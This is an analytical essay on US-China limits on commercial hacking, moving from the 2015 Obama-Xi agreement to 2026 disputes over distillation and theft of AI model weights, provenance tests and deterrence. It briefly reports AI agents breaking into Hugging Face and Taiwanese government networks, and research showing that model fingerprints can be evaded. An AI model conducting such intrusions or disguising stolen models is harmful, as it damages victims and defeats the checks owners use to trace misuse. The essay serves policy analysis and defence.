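American officials gave the indictments much of the credit for the decline. Current and former officials told The Washington Post in late 2015 that the PLA had scaled back its commercial theft after the May 2014 indictments and had not substantially resumed it, according to Roll Call's *Chinese Military Reduced American Hacks American After Indictments* (2015). The indicted officers were unlikely to face trial, but the charges showed that American investigators could trace a theft to a named person, which may have led Beijing to expect to be caught more often. However,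 officials who approved of the prosecution are not neutral judges of its effect. The threat of sanctions came too late to explain most of the decline, but it explains China's promise much better, since Beijing sent Meng to negotiate only after news of the sanctions came out.

China also had its own reasons to keep the agreement. James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, told MIT Technology Review that China was complying because it wanted to modernise the PLA and reduce corruption. Some army hackers may have been taking outside work. The 2014 indictment alleges that a state-owned company hired the PLA's Unit 61398 to build a secret database of corporate intelligence. Lewis thought less commercial hacking was no great loss to China as a whole but "a huge loss for individual companies and PLA units". If he was right, Xi may have agreed to stop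 hacking that he didn't want the army to do anyway.

Xi's anti-corruption campaign began early enough to account for a decline in 2014, but the main military reorganisation came too late. The Strategic Support Force, which brought most of the PLA's hackers under one command, was created in December 2015, after most of the decline. FireEye also found no coordinated change in how the groups operated. One group attacked chemical companies in Germany, Japan and the United States from mid-2014 to June 2016 without changing its tools. If Beijing ordered everyone to stop, some hackers either ignored the order or did not work for the state.

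A more cynical explanation is that China moved the work to better hackers. Segal and Laskai suggest that Beijing may have planned all along to shift commercial spying from the PLA to the more skilled Ministry of State Security, and used the agreement to gain diplomatic credit for the change. In early 2016, the American security company CrowdStrike was already reporting that civilian agencies had targeted foreign healthcare and technology firms to help China's economy, according to The Christian Science Monitor. FireEye's figures cannot rule this out, because they would fall whether hackers stopped or merely hid. But the shift probably doesn't account for the whole decline. In November 2018, when the senior NSA official Rob Joyce accused China of violating the agreement, he still said that attacks had dropped "dramatically" since 2015 (South China Morning Post's *Is China violating anti-hacking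 agreement with the US?*). The NSA has its own sources, and Joyce had no obvious reason to flatter China.

Reciprocity in kind played little part, because America had not offered to give up anything it admitted doing. There are signs, though, that China's restraint depended on how the target country might respond. One group that FireEye followed apparently stopped attacking American organisations after 2014 but went on to break into organisations in Taiwan, India and Japan. According to Segal, the Russian security company Kaspersky reported that Chinese hacking of Russia's defence, nuclear and aviation industries nearly tripled in the first seven months of 2016. An anti-corruption drive should have reduced unauthorised hacking everywhere, so it does not explain a shift from one country to another. However, much of the hacking in Russia was probably military espionage, which China's promise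 to America did not cover.

Pressure and domestic reform together explain the early decline better than the promise does. The promise may have helped keep hacking low for the next two years, but no figures separate its effect from the effects of pressure and reform.

### From the G20 to the trade war

Other governments quickly copied the promise. Britain reached a similar agreement with China a month later, and Canada and Australia also made their own. In November 2015 the leaders of the G20, a group of the world's largest economies, adopted almost the same words at their summit in Antalya, Turkey. Burke (2021), in *The Obama-Xi Summit and the Prospects for a Global Norm*, doubts that the G20 leaders would have done so without the earlier deal between the two biggest powers. But Obama and Xi had never defined the wording that the G20 copied, and wider support did not make a breach any easier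 to prove.

The United States and China reaffirmed the commitment in October 2017. A month later the Justice Department indicted three people from Boyusec, a Chinese cybersecurity firm, for hacking Moody's Analytics, Siemens and the satellite navigation company Trimble. In March 2018 a US trade investigation, which became the basis for tariffs on Chinese goods, found that China was still hacking American firms for commercial secrets. Most of the thefts it described in detail dated from before the agreement. *Careful what you wish for* (2018), published by the Center for a New American Security, found fairly limited evidence of intrusions since 2015 that plainly broke the agreement's terms. It also suggested that the word "knowingly" in the agreement had encouraged China to make its operations easier to deny.

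As late as July 2018, Lewis said that most people thought the agreement was holding, though the trade war might end it (Mitchell (2018), in *CSIS' Lewis*). Joyce's accusation came four months later, and China's foreign ministry replied that the accusation had no factual basis. In December the Justice Department charged two alleged members of APT10, a group that had broken into companies that run other firms' computer systems and used that access to reach those firms. According to IELR Blog's *U.S. Indicts 2 Chinese Hackers Associated with the Chinese Government* (2018), the victims were in at least 12 countries. One was Britain, whose foreign secretary accused China of an extensive campaign to steal commercial secrets, despite China's agreement with Britain.

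The two sides had no agreed way to establish the facts, so each could keep its own account of who had broken the promise. The Friedrich Naumann Foundation's *China's Expanding Cyber Playbook* finds that China has regularly denied hacking allegations since 2013 and, since 2023, has also published its own reports to refute them.

The trade war probably weakened the link between theft and sanctions that had supported restraint. If a theft would gain China 2 points but bring sanctions that made it lose 3, China does better to hold back. If it expects to lose the same 3 points in a trade dispute whether or not it steals, it does better to steal. Segal and Laskai similarly suggest that Chinese officials, facing tariffs and limits on investment, may have seen little left to gain by keeping the agreement. The Trump administration made an end to the hacking a condition for easing the trade war, but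 that would deter China only if it believed that stopping would bring relief. Eric Geller reported in Politico that, as trade tensions grew, experts had seen hacking return to its earlier pace and spread to technology with both military and commercial uses.

Burke adds two other possible reasons for the agreement's decline. Xi may have regarded it as a personal commitment to Obama that lapsed when Obama left office. And during Trump's first term, American officials began to treat economic security as part of national security, which blurred the distinction they had persuaded China to accept.

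Ten years after the promise, Western assessments describe China as a more capable opponent. *A Playbook for Winning the Cyber War* (Pusztaszeri, 2025) calls China's increasingly sophisticated operations the foremost cyber threat to the United States and its allies. Ciaran Martin argues in *Typhoons in Cyberspace* that the transformation of China's capabilities has altered the danger to Western countries from hacking more than anything else in over ten years. Much of this improvement would have happened without any agreement. But if American pressure helped to move commercial theft from careless army units to professional spies, it reduced the number of thefts and made the remaining ones harder to trace.

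## Is there a limit on taking AI models that Washington and Beijing would both recognise?

The 2015 promise covered trade secrets of every kind. In 2026 the dispute turned to one kind, the capabilities of American AI models, and American companies made the first accusations of the year. In February, OpenAI told a congressional committee on China that it had evidence of continuing attempts by the Chinese company DeepSeek to distill its models, including by "new, obfuscated methods", according to Defense One (2026). Later that month, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) described about 24,000 fraudulent accounts that three Chinese firms used for more than 16 million exchanges with the company's Claude models.

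The firms wanted the skills that set Claude apart, such as writing code and using software tools. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the firms went through resellers that control many accounts, in one case more than 20,000 at once.

Anthropic competes with these firms, and it used the same post to argue for export controls on advanced chips, which it already supported. But OpenAI and Google made similar disclosures, and the US government soon took up the complaint.

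### What Washington did

On 23 April Michael Kratsios, the president's chief science adviser, sent federal agencies a memorandum, NSTM-4, accusing foreign entities, mostly in China, of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distill American models. According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, which quotes the memorandum, he promised to share information with AI companies, help them work out defences and "explore" ways of holding the culprits accountable. The next day the State Department reportedly told its diplomats to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, and sent Beijing a formal message.

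Congress was working on penalties at the same time. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), as introduced on 15 April, would give the State Department 180 days to identify foreign firms that were extracting capabilities from closed American models. The department would publish their names on an "AI Model Extraction Attackers List". Officials would then decide whether to put firms on the Entity List, which restricts what Americans may export to them, and the president could freeze their property in the United States. The Center for Data Innovation reports that the House Foreign Affairs Committee backed the bill unanimously, after which the bill still needed to pass both houses.

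The bill would allow but not require the president to impose these sanctions. Just Security describes this as a strength, because Washington could spare a firm that stopped and made verifiable commitments. If the sanctions were automatic, Washington could not offer to withhold them in return.

In July the administration accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable model. In a post quoted in Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026), Kratsios said that legitimate distillation played "a vital role" in open innovation, but that "large-scale, covert industrial distillation" to steal American technology was unacceptable.

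The most detailed accusations came on 8 September, in an advisory from the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The table lists them alongside Anthropic's February figures, using the summary in The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Tokens are the pieces of words that a language model reads and writes.

| Firm | Exchanges with Claude, according to Anthropic | What the three agencies alleged |
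|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Campaigns since late 2024 against Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Millions of exchanges with Claude and GPT from mid-2025 |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Extraction of reasoning and training data, and attempts to manipulate Claude Code |
| Alibaba | No February figure | Distillation of Claude and GPT-5 in late 2025 |
| StepFun | No February figure | Extraction of reasoning and coding skills in late 2025 and early 2026 |
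| Z.AI | No February figure | Billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by mid-2026 |

The agencies called distillation "the core, not merely a supplement" of how these firms develop their models. They said only that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness". In 2015 each government promised not to conduct theft or knowingly support it, but awareness alone would not break that promise. If the agencies are right, Beijing could stop the distillation only by policing its own companies.

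### What China answered

China's embassy in Washington called the April accusations "pure slander", PC Gamer reported. In September an embassy spokesman, Liu Chang, dismissed the advisory as a deliberate attack on China's progress in AI. None of the six companies answered The Next Web's requests for comment.

Both replies reject the accusation. Beijing could also defend distillation as a standard technique. That would be a more serious obstacle to a shared limit, because a government that considers a practice normal sees no limit to respect.

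It would also be the stronger reply, since developers distill their own models and the three agencies accept that the technique is legitimate and useful, according to Intelligence Community News' *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns*. The Americans object to distillation without permission, behind false identities. A Chinese official could reply that a private company decides who gets permission, under terms of service it wrote itself, and that no Chinese firm can lawfully meet those terms if the company refuses to sell to China. That argument does not excuse 24,000 fraudulent accounts, but it does explain why Beijing might regard the matter as a breach of contract rather than theft by a state.

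How much distillation matters is also uncertain. Just Security, which favours sanctions, conceded in the spring that the public record did not show how central distillation was to any particular firm. The September advisory asserts that distillation is central, and points out that DeepSeek's well-known training cost of $5.6 million excludes what it spent obtaining data by this method.

### What is known about stolen weights

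These accusations concern distillation, and they are no evidence that anyone has copied a model's weights. Much less is publicly known about weight theft.

The Washington Times (2026) cites a report by the security company CrowdStrike that linked Chinese hackers to more than 58 per cent of targeted state-sponsored attacks on technology companies. The hackers were especially interested in AI assets. This shows motive and effort, but "AI assets" could mean source code or research notes as easily as model weights.

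In a second, less clear case, the Trump administration pressed Anthropic to disable its Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models worldwide after a hacking incident linked to China, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*. Switching off a service stops people misusing it but not a thief who already has the weights, so the remedy suggests that officials were worried about access to the service. Neither case is a documented theft of a frontier model's weights by a state.

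### What the presidents agreed

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times in 2026 before December, including in Beijing in May. On 19 May a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said that the presidents had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI between the two governments, as reported in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The White House fact sheet of 17 May covers Boeing aircraft, beef, rare earths and Iran but does not mention AI. These official statements do not support some websites' reports that the presidents signed an AI pact in Beijing, or others' reports that nothing came of the meeting.

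Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went a little further in May, saying the two countries would "set up a protocol" to keep AI models out of the hands of non-state actors, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Such a protocol would not stop either government from taking the other's models.

Before Xi's visit to Washington in September, Asia Times reported that protecting intellectual property would be near the top of the agenda, but it is missing from the results that China published. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists an AI dialogue to exchange views on risks and benefits, with a meeting due in November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. It does not mention model theft or distillation. Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026) quotes Foreign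 Minister Wang Yi's account that the presidents agreed to work together to prevent the misuse and abuse of AI. Wang's phrase is vague enough for each government to read its own complaint into it.

The Americans described the same outcome differently, calling the new body the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that, according to the White House, the two leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". Xinhua's list still uses "AI". The difference may be harmless, but the two governments publish different names for their own dialogue and are some way from a common definition of theft.

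In November the presidents met again in Shenzhen. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This is one participant's account, given in a television interview, and the agreement he described limits how the two armies use their own AI. Both leaders have said they plan to attend the G20 summit in the United States in December. Patrick (2026), in *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’*, reported in July that American planners saw the summit mainly as a setting for a meeting between the two. At the start of December they had not yet met there.

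### Five limits the two sides might keep

Since the summits have produced no written limit, any restraint would have to depend on a limit that both sides can identify for themselves. By Schelling's reasoning, it should be simple and mark a difference in kind, and the side it disadvantages must prefer it to having no limit. The table applies these three tests to five candidates.

| Candidate limit | Is it simple? | Is it a difference in kind? | Would the disadvantaged side accept it? |
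|---|---|---|---|
| No theft of weights | Yes | Yes, with some awkward cases | Perhaps, for something in return |
| No distillation | No | No | Unlikely |
| No theft for commercial use | In wording only | No | China did in 2015 |
| No sabotage | Fairly | Mostly | Probably |
| No release of stolen models | Yes | Yes | Probably, though not openly |

**No distillation** is the limit that Washington has argued for most, and it fails all three tests. A complete ban is unworkable because everyone distills, so the limit has to be qualified. Kratsios's qualifiers were "large-scale", "covert" and "industrial", which raise the same kind of question as "some gas" did for Schelling, such as how large counts as large-scale. Anthropic's figures work out at about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy customer might also reach. The suspicious sign was the pattern across thousands of accounts.

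The House bill defines a "model extraction attack" as unauthorised querying to build or improve another model, if the person doing it gets round access controls, uses false credentials or breaks terms of service that forbid such use. Officials may infer the purpose from evidence such as the volume and timing of the queries. A court could apply that definition, but two rival governments could hardly converge on it without discussing it. The clause on terms of service also lets an American company change what counts as an attack by rewriting its contract.

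A narrower rule against false identities would be much clearer, since a firm either opened an account in its own name or did not. But if a developer refuses all Chinese customers, Chinese firms that obey the rule would have to do without its model. The burden would fall almost entirely on Chinese firms, and Beijing would have to enforce the rule against them. Asia Times reported that Chinese commentators already expect Washington to use the AI talks to tighten its controls.

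**No theft of weights** is a far better candidate. Millions of customers send questions to models every day, but nobody obtains a secret file of weights through ordinary business. A thief with only a small part of the file generally cannot run the model, so there is no obvious stopping point between taking none of it and taking all of it.

The limit would be simplest if it covered all closed weights. Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted by the Washington Examiner, expected the two governments to start their talks with basic terms such as what counts as a frontier model. A limit on frontier models alone would depend on that definition, which would need revising every few months. A limit of "no weights" would not need the definition. It would also not need an exception for open-weight models, because their developers have already given the weights away.

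Some cases would still be awkward. An employee might steal the weights and sell them to a foreign ministry that had never asked for them. Spies could also steal the training methods instead, which might be worth nearly as much to a state with enough computing power. Excluding training methods would make the limit easier to accept but less protective.

China has reasons both to reject this limit and to accept it. American developers keep their best weights secret, while Chinese firms publish many of theirs, so the limit would mostly protect American property. China's intelligence service also has a defensive reason to want American weights. But the limit would not cover distillation or require Beijing to admit anything, and China accepted an equally lopsided promise in 2015, when it faced possible sanctions.

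### A product and a weapon in one file

**No theft for commercial use** has a precedent, since Obama and Xi agreed on that wording, and officials looking for a limit would probably think of it first. It was already hard to apply when FireEye could not tell whether stolen navigation software was meant for manufacturers or for an army, and it is even harder to apply to an AI model.

The weights of a general-purpose model are useful to companies and to military and intelligence services, whereas a stolen chemical formula is useful mainly to a chemical company and a stolen war plan mainly to an army. One copy of the weights could help a software company write code for its customers and help an intelligence service look for flaws in a foreign power grid. The thief doesn't have to choose between these uses when taking the file, or later. So even a victim who knew everything about the theft could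 not tell whether the thief had broken a rule about purpose.

American critics of distillation make this argument themselves. The Center for Data Innovation lists lost research investment, help to foreign armed forces and missing safety guardrails all as harms of distillation. An earlier article in Just Security argues that extracted capabilities reach the Chinese military through "military-civil fusion", Beijing's policy of sharing technology between civilian firms and the armed forces. The sponsors of the House bill call model extraction a threat to national security as well as to companies' intellectual property.

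They may well be right, but the argument undoes the rule that American officials spent years defending. If a commercial model is a national security asset, spying on it is ordinary espionage, which both countries practise and the 2015 wording permitted. A Chinese official could say that his intelligence service had copied Claude Mythos to learn which Chinese systems it could break into. Washington would have trouble calling that commercial theft after describing the same technology as vital to its security.

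### Two limits on what a thief does next

The last two candidates would not restrict theft itself. One, **no sabotage**, would forbid either side from damaging the other's models, training runs or data centres. Copying a file is different in kind from wrecking it. Both countries also have expensive systems to lose, so this limit would be less one-sided than the others.

The line between theft and sabotage is not always clear. The three agencies suggested in September that American developers quietly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers. The Next Web objected that some ordinary customers would get worse answers without knowing it. A Chinese firm whose model learned from the altered answers might call them sabotage, while the American developer would say it was defending its property. An intruder with enough network access to copy a model can often damage it too, so the victim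 would have to trust that the intruder had only copied it.

**No release of stolen models** would mean that a state which stole another's weights kept them to itself. Publication is all-or-nothing and irreversible, and everyone can see that it has happened, even if the publisher denies where the model came from. A thief also has a selfish reason not to publish, because doing so would give the same capability to every other state and criminal group. The rule is therefore closer to Myerson's game of friendliness and aggression than to a prisoner's dilemma.

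It is also closest to what the two governments have said they want. Bessent's protocol was meant to keep models from non-state actors, and Wang spoke of preventing misuse. But the rule would have to stay tacit, because a government that denies stealing models can hardly promise to handle stolen models carefully. For Beijing to accept it, the rule would also have to leave out distilled models, since Chinese firms publish many of their models. Anthropic objects that when firms publish distilled models, dangerous capabilities spread beyond any government's control.

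### One word for two acts

The best available limit for protecting a model in the first place is between querying it and copying its weights. American officials have not made this limit clear. The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act has "theft" in its title and lists weights among the things at risk, but its central definition covers only querying. It would apparently not cover a hacker who copied the weights without querying the model.

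Using the word "theft" for both distillation and the copying of model weights could make the copying of weights more likely. In Schelling's example, an army stops at a river because crossing it would plainly begin something new. If Washington already describes distillation as theft on an industrial scale, a Chinese intelligence chief may conclude that China has already crossed the line, and that copying the weights would provoke little further American anger or sanctions. Washington could correct this by reserving a different word, and a heavier penalty, for copying weights, but Chinese firms might then take the lighter penalty for distillation as permission to carry on.

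## Would a theft of model weights be noticed and traced?

A thief who copies a model's weights leaves the original file in place, so the developer's service keeps running and its customers notice nothing. The thief can then run the copy on machines that no outsider sees. The line between querying a model and copying its weights may be the clearest limit available, but a state could cross it without the other side knowing.

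The size of a model's weights offers some protection against theft. Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, estimated that a leading model's weights take up several terabytes, and thought that stealing them would be difficult but possible. A training method is far easier to take. Toner points out that a valuable one may fit in a single sentence, and that researchers carry such knowledge to new employers. In 2023 an intruder got into OpenAI's internal communication channels and took information of this kind. The New York Times reported the breach the following year.

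An insider is harder to spot than an intruder, because an employee who opens a confidential file may be doing their job. While working at Google in 2022 and 2023, Linwei Ding took large amounts of confidential material, much of it about the company's AI chips. In January 2026 he became the first person convicted on AI-related charges under the US Economic Espionage Act.

Distillation leaves a much better trail in the developer's own records than weight theft does, because a stolen copy sends no data back to the developer. That trail is how Anthropic could count the accounts and exchanges, and why three US agencies could name six firms in September. The same difference applies to hacking with AI. Just Security writes that Anthropic discovered and stopped GTG-1002, a group that used Claude to run cyber operations, only because the group had chosen a model whose maker could see what the group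 was doing.

### How a victim might find out

The developer's security logs may show an odd login or a large transfer. American intelligence may come across the copy or overhear officials discussing it. Someone who worked on the theft may defect. Thieves also make mistakes. SC Media's *Chinese actors leverage AI tools for automated cyberattacks* (2026) reports that in June 2026 researchers from the security company Hunt.io found 13 servers in Hong Kong that held victims' source code and the hackers' own logs. A rival may also release a model that behaves suspiciously like the original.

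The developer controls only one of these, its logs, and intruders often evade them for months. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) summarises more than 500,000 hours of investigations by the security company Mandiant in 2025. The median intruder was inside a network for 14 days before anyone noticed, up from 11 the year before. For espionage the median was 122 days, and intruders using one backdoor, BRICKSTORM, stayed for nearly 400 days. Mandiant attributes the rise largely to long-running espionage and to North Koreans who had taken IT jobs under cover. Spies often hide in devices at the edge of a network, such as routers, which ordinary security software does not monitor.

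Even the espionage figure may be too low for state operations, because it covers only intrusions that somebody found. Just over half of the victims detected the intrusion themselves. The rest learned of it from outside, some of them presumably through a criminal's ransom demand, which a spy would not send. A company that discovers an intruder may also not know what the intruder copied. Many companies delete their logs after 90 days, and under that policy the record of the first entry would have been gone by the time of discovery in more than half of the espionage cases. But a frontier AI developer has more reason than the average company to watch its network, and a file of several terabytes leaving that network would be unusual.

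How much a delay matters depends on how long the model stays ahead. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, assumes that a sophisticated adversary without access to a model would need about 1.05 years, on average, to get an adequate substitute. This figure is an input to a theoretical model, not a measurement. It includes substitutes obtained by theft, so catching up without stealing might take longer. But competition could make the lead much shorter, so the table includes a lead of six months.

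| Time before discovery | Share of a six-month lead already gone | Share of a 1.05-year lead already gone |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days (all intrusions) | 8% | 4% |
| 122 days (espionage) | 67% | 32% |
| Nearly 400 days (BRICKSTORM) | All of it | About all of it |

With a δ of 0.9, the threat of permanent retaliation worked only if the victim responded within six rounds. If a round is a month, a delay of 122 days is within that limit and one of 400 days is far beyond it. But a stolen frontier model is worth most in its first months, so even 122 days may be too long.

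### Recognising a copy

If a suspicious model appears, researchers can test where it came from in several ways. A language model passes text through a series of layers, each altering the previous layer's output. In *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026) run the same 200 prompts through two models and compare how strongly each layer alters the text's internal representation. Models that share an ancestor show similar patterns.

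The other tests need only a model's outputs. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) relies on the fact that a model best retains the data it was trained on last. Developers usually shuffle their training data, so only a model descended from theirs should predict the later examples slightly better than the earlier ones. *Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) looks for mistakes that two models share. *TokenPrint* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026) compares the words that each model ranks as most likely to come next.

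| Test | What the tester needs | Accuracy | After further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues | The suspect model's internal workings | No errors in 770 comparisons | Almost perfect match after 700 billion tokens |
| Kuditipudi and colleagues | Many queries, and the order of the training data | Chance of a false match about 1 in 100 million or less for all but six of more than 40 models | Still below 1 in 10,000 after 2.3 trillion tokens |
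| Zhang and colleagues | Answers to 40 multiple-choice questions | Finds 88% of related models, with 1% false alarms | Test set included fine-tuned models |
| Wu and colleagues | Likeliest next words for 250 prompts | True parent ranked first in one case of five, and in the top two in all five | All five had been trained further |

These are large improvements. On the same comparisons, four older tests that use only outputs found between 7 and 19 per cent of related models at the same false-alarm rate. An older test based on weights scored the model that had trained on 700 billion more tokens at 0.02, where 1 means identical. Three other methods that examine a model's internals wrongly matched between 71 and 100 per cent of unrelated pairs.

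Still, a 1 per cent false-alarm rate is too high for a search through many models. If a developer tests 100 models and one is a stolen copy, Zhang and colleagues' test will probably catch the copy, but it will also flag about one innocent model. A match would be right only 47 per cent of the time. Zhang and colleagues say the test should not be the sole basis for an accusation. Tang and colleagues' test raised no false alarms on 672 unrelated pairs, but that could happen even if its true false-alarm rate were almost half a per cent. Their main test also used models with at most about 14 billion weights, while a file of several terabytes implies a trillion or more.

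Output tests may also fail to distinguish theft from distillation. Wu and colleagues found that models trained separately on identical data resembled each other more than fine-tuned models resembled their parent models. In one of their five cases, the closest match was a model that had learned from the same teacher but started from different weights. A Chinese model that gives Claude's answers may therefore have Claude's weights or may only have been trained on Claude's answers. If a limit covers only weights, training on the answers would not break it.

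A thief who expects an ownership test can prepare for it. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025) found that attackers could completely evade most existing output-based fingerprinting schemes while keeping the model useful. Tang and colleagues tried a similar attack on their own method, and it succeeded only when the attacker knew the test prompts. Ordinary retraining is less of a threat. In *The Shape of Ownership* (2026), light fine-tuning left an ownership mark detectable in 87 to 99 per cent of queries. Marks meant to expose distillation seem more fragile, and *Watermark Basins* (2026) reports that further fine-tuning can weaken them.

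All of these tests need a suspect model to test. *AttnDiff* (2026), which describes another test of a model's internals, assumes that the owner can examine a "released or seized" copy. An intelligence service that uses stolen weights only in its own data centre gives the owner no such copy. So the tests are much better suited to checking whether a state has published a stolen model than whether it has taken one.

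### Who did it?

A developer that knows its weights have been stolen may still not know who has them, because states often hire others to do their hacking. *Dark models* (Lee, 2026) describes a group of contractors that the FBI calls QTFY. The group had operated since May 2018 and worked for a company in Nanjing whose clients included China's Ministry of State Security and the Chinese army. The US Justice Department seized internet domains used by the group on 26 August 2026. To blame Beijing for a theft by such a group, investigators would have to link the intrusion to the hackers, the hackers to the company, and the company to a ministry that ordered the job. If they are 80 per cent sure of each link, they are only 51 per cent sure of the whole chain.

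Kang Lee, of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, argues that AI is making Chinese cyberattacks harder to detect and punish. An American company may notice and report a hacker who uses its model, but the makers of Chinese models do not report such incidents. In July 2026 a system of up to eight AI agents spent four days attacking Taiwanese government networks and took more than 2,500 personnel records. Dream, the Israeli company that described the attack, could not tell which model the agents had used. AI can also make hackers harder to trace. Lawfare describes a group called SilkParasite that uses AI in its spying programmes and regularly changes its servers and file names, so investigators struggle to link one operation to the next.

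Lee is right that investigators are losing a source of evidence, but they had it only briefly. They traced many attacks before hackers used AI models, when no model company was watching the hackers. Human engineers built QTFY's scanning system, and the Justice Department still identified the group's clients. The choice of model also reveals little about the hacker. The campaign that Hunt.io uncovered was Chinese, according to SC Media, and used both DeepSeek and Anthropic's Claude Code.

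A victim can also know almost everything about an intrusion except who was behind it. In July 2026 an AI agent broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. The company's investigators reconstructed the timeline from more than 17,000 recorded events. When Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, it had reported the case to law enforcement but did not know which model had powered the attack. Five days later OpenAI announced that its own models were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The public therefore learned who was responsible 12 days after the attack began on 9 July, by the timeline in Forlini (2026), *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*. It found out because OpenAI came forward, which a ministry that had ordered a theft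 would be very unlikely to do.

### Evidence that a government can show

A government that publicly accuses a rival of theft needs stronger evidence than a company that only has to remove an intruder, because the government has to convince other people. As with other kinds of spying, it may lose a source by publishing its best evidence. If Washington revealed that its spies had seen a copy of Claude running in a Chinese ministry, the ministry would know which system to search for the leak.

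Publishing a technical test can also make it useless. Tang and colleagues' method depends on secret prompts, so an owner who reveals them to prove a theft helps the thief disguise the copy. Kuditipudi and colleagues designed their test to work even when it is public, but other people can verify the result only if the developer discloses some of the training data and the order in which it was used. Developers are reluctant to do this because of copyright claims and competitors. The researchers suggest disclosing only a harmless part, such as the order of the Wikipedia articles.

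Some improvements would require no publicity. Kutscher recommends keeping logs for much longer than 90 days, which would help a company date an intrusion and work out what it lost. Ferren, Segal and Doshi, in *The Cyber Gap*, call for shared visibility into Chinese hacking campaigns. For AI developers, this could mean pooling forensic evidence, since a trace found by one company may help another detect an intruder it has missed. Toner also favours sharing threat intelligence, and warns that too narrow a focus on distillation could draw resources away from other threats. Defenders also need suitable tools. When Hugging Face investigated an attack on its systems, it first tried leading commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the requests, so it used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese firm Z.AI.

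A legal duty to report suspected weight theft would help because a company may prefer to keep quiet about an embarrassing loss. If companies reported to the government in confidence, officials could compare the reports with intelligence without alerting the thief. An independent auditor could run the provenance test and publish only the result, to protect the prompts and training data. Allies might accept the finding, but the Chinese government would have little reason to trust an auditor chosen by the US government.

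The channel for AI incidents that Trump and Xi agreed on in September could help with false alarms. If an American company's agent broke into a Chinese laboratory by accident, Washington could say so before Beijing concluded that it was under attack. The channel would be less useful after a deliberate theft, because the thief would deny it and the victim would have to protect its source. Washington could tell Beijing privately that it knew about a theft without explaining how, but Beijing would then have to decide whether Washington was bluffing.

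## Can each side punish the other for stealing models?

Suppose that Washington discovers a theft, is sure that Beijing ordered it, and wants to respond in kind. American spies could try to copy a leading Chinese model, but downloading one might be easier. On 17 July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion weights. According to The Straits Times' *Chinese start-up Moonshot unveils ‘world’s largest’ open AI model Kimi K3* (2026), the company said that its performance approached that of Anthropic's Fable. Moonshot planned to publish the weights by 27 July, so stealing them on launch day would have given the United States access only about ten days earlier.

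### What Chinese developers publish, and why

Alibaba followed the same pattern in August, when it released Qwen3.8-Max, its most powerful model, and promised to publish the weights the following week (Zhang, 2026, *Alibaba, MiniMax to open-source new AI models*). But Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI all have closed models as well as open ones, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026).

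Chinese companies publish their models partly because they are short of chips. Moonshot had to stop accepting new subscribers three days after it launched K3 because it lacked the computing capacity to meet demand. Krywko (2026), in *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*, explains that open weights let other organisations run the model on their own machines. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, adds that an open release attracts investors and staff, wins goodwill abroad and puts pressure on American developers' high prices. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China see open releases as a state strategy to make other countries dependent on Chinese technology. Companies short of chips and a government seeking influence could both favour open models, but Webster thinks Beijing has not yet decided how to balance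 openness against control.

American models are still ahead, though the size of the lead depends on the test. In July the British AI Security Institute and its American counterpart tested K3 on a simulated 32-step break-in to a corporate network. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) report in *Sovereign by necessity?* that K3 completed 17 steps on average, while the leading American models completed 28.5. K3 finished the attack in one attempt out of ten, and the strongest American models finished it in six or seven out of ten. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so the results compare what the models can do rather than what an ordinary customer could get from them.

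Shen (2026), in *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*, cites analysts who thought K3 could cut the overall American lead to weeks. The House committees also argue that nobody can now assume a safe lead of six months in cybersecurity. They note that in September an American developer found Z.AI's newest open model about as good at building complete cyberattacks as Mythos Preview, which had seemed too dangerous for general release five months earlier. But that gap is still close to six months, and Anthropic had replaced Mythos Preview by then, so a Chinese intelligence service would still gain something by stealing the best American weights.

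### How little retaliation in kind would cost

Suppose that American theft of Chinese models would lower China's payoff by only 0.1 points a round. With the standard payoffs, China would get 4.9 a round if both countries kept stealing, compared with 3 if both refrained. It would prefer mutual theft, and no δ would be high enough to deter it from stealing.

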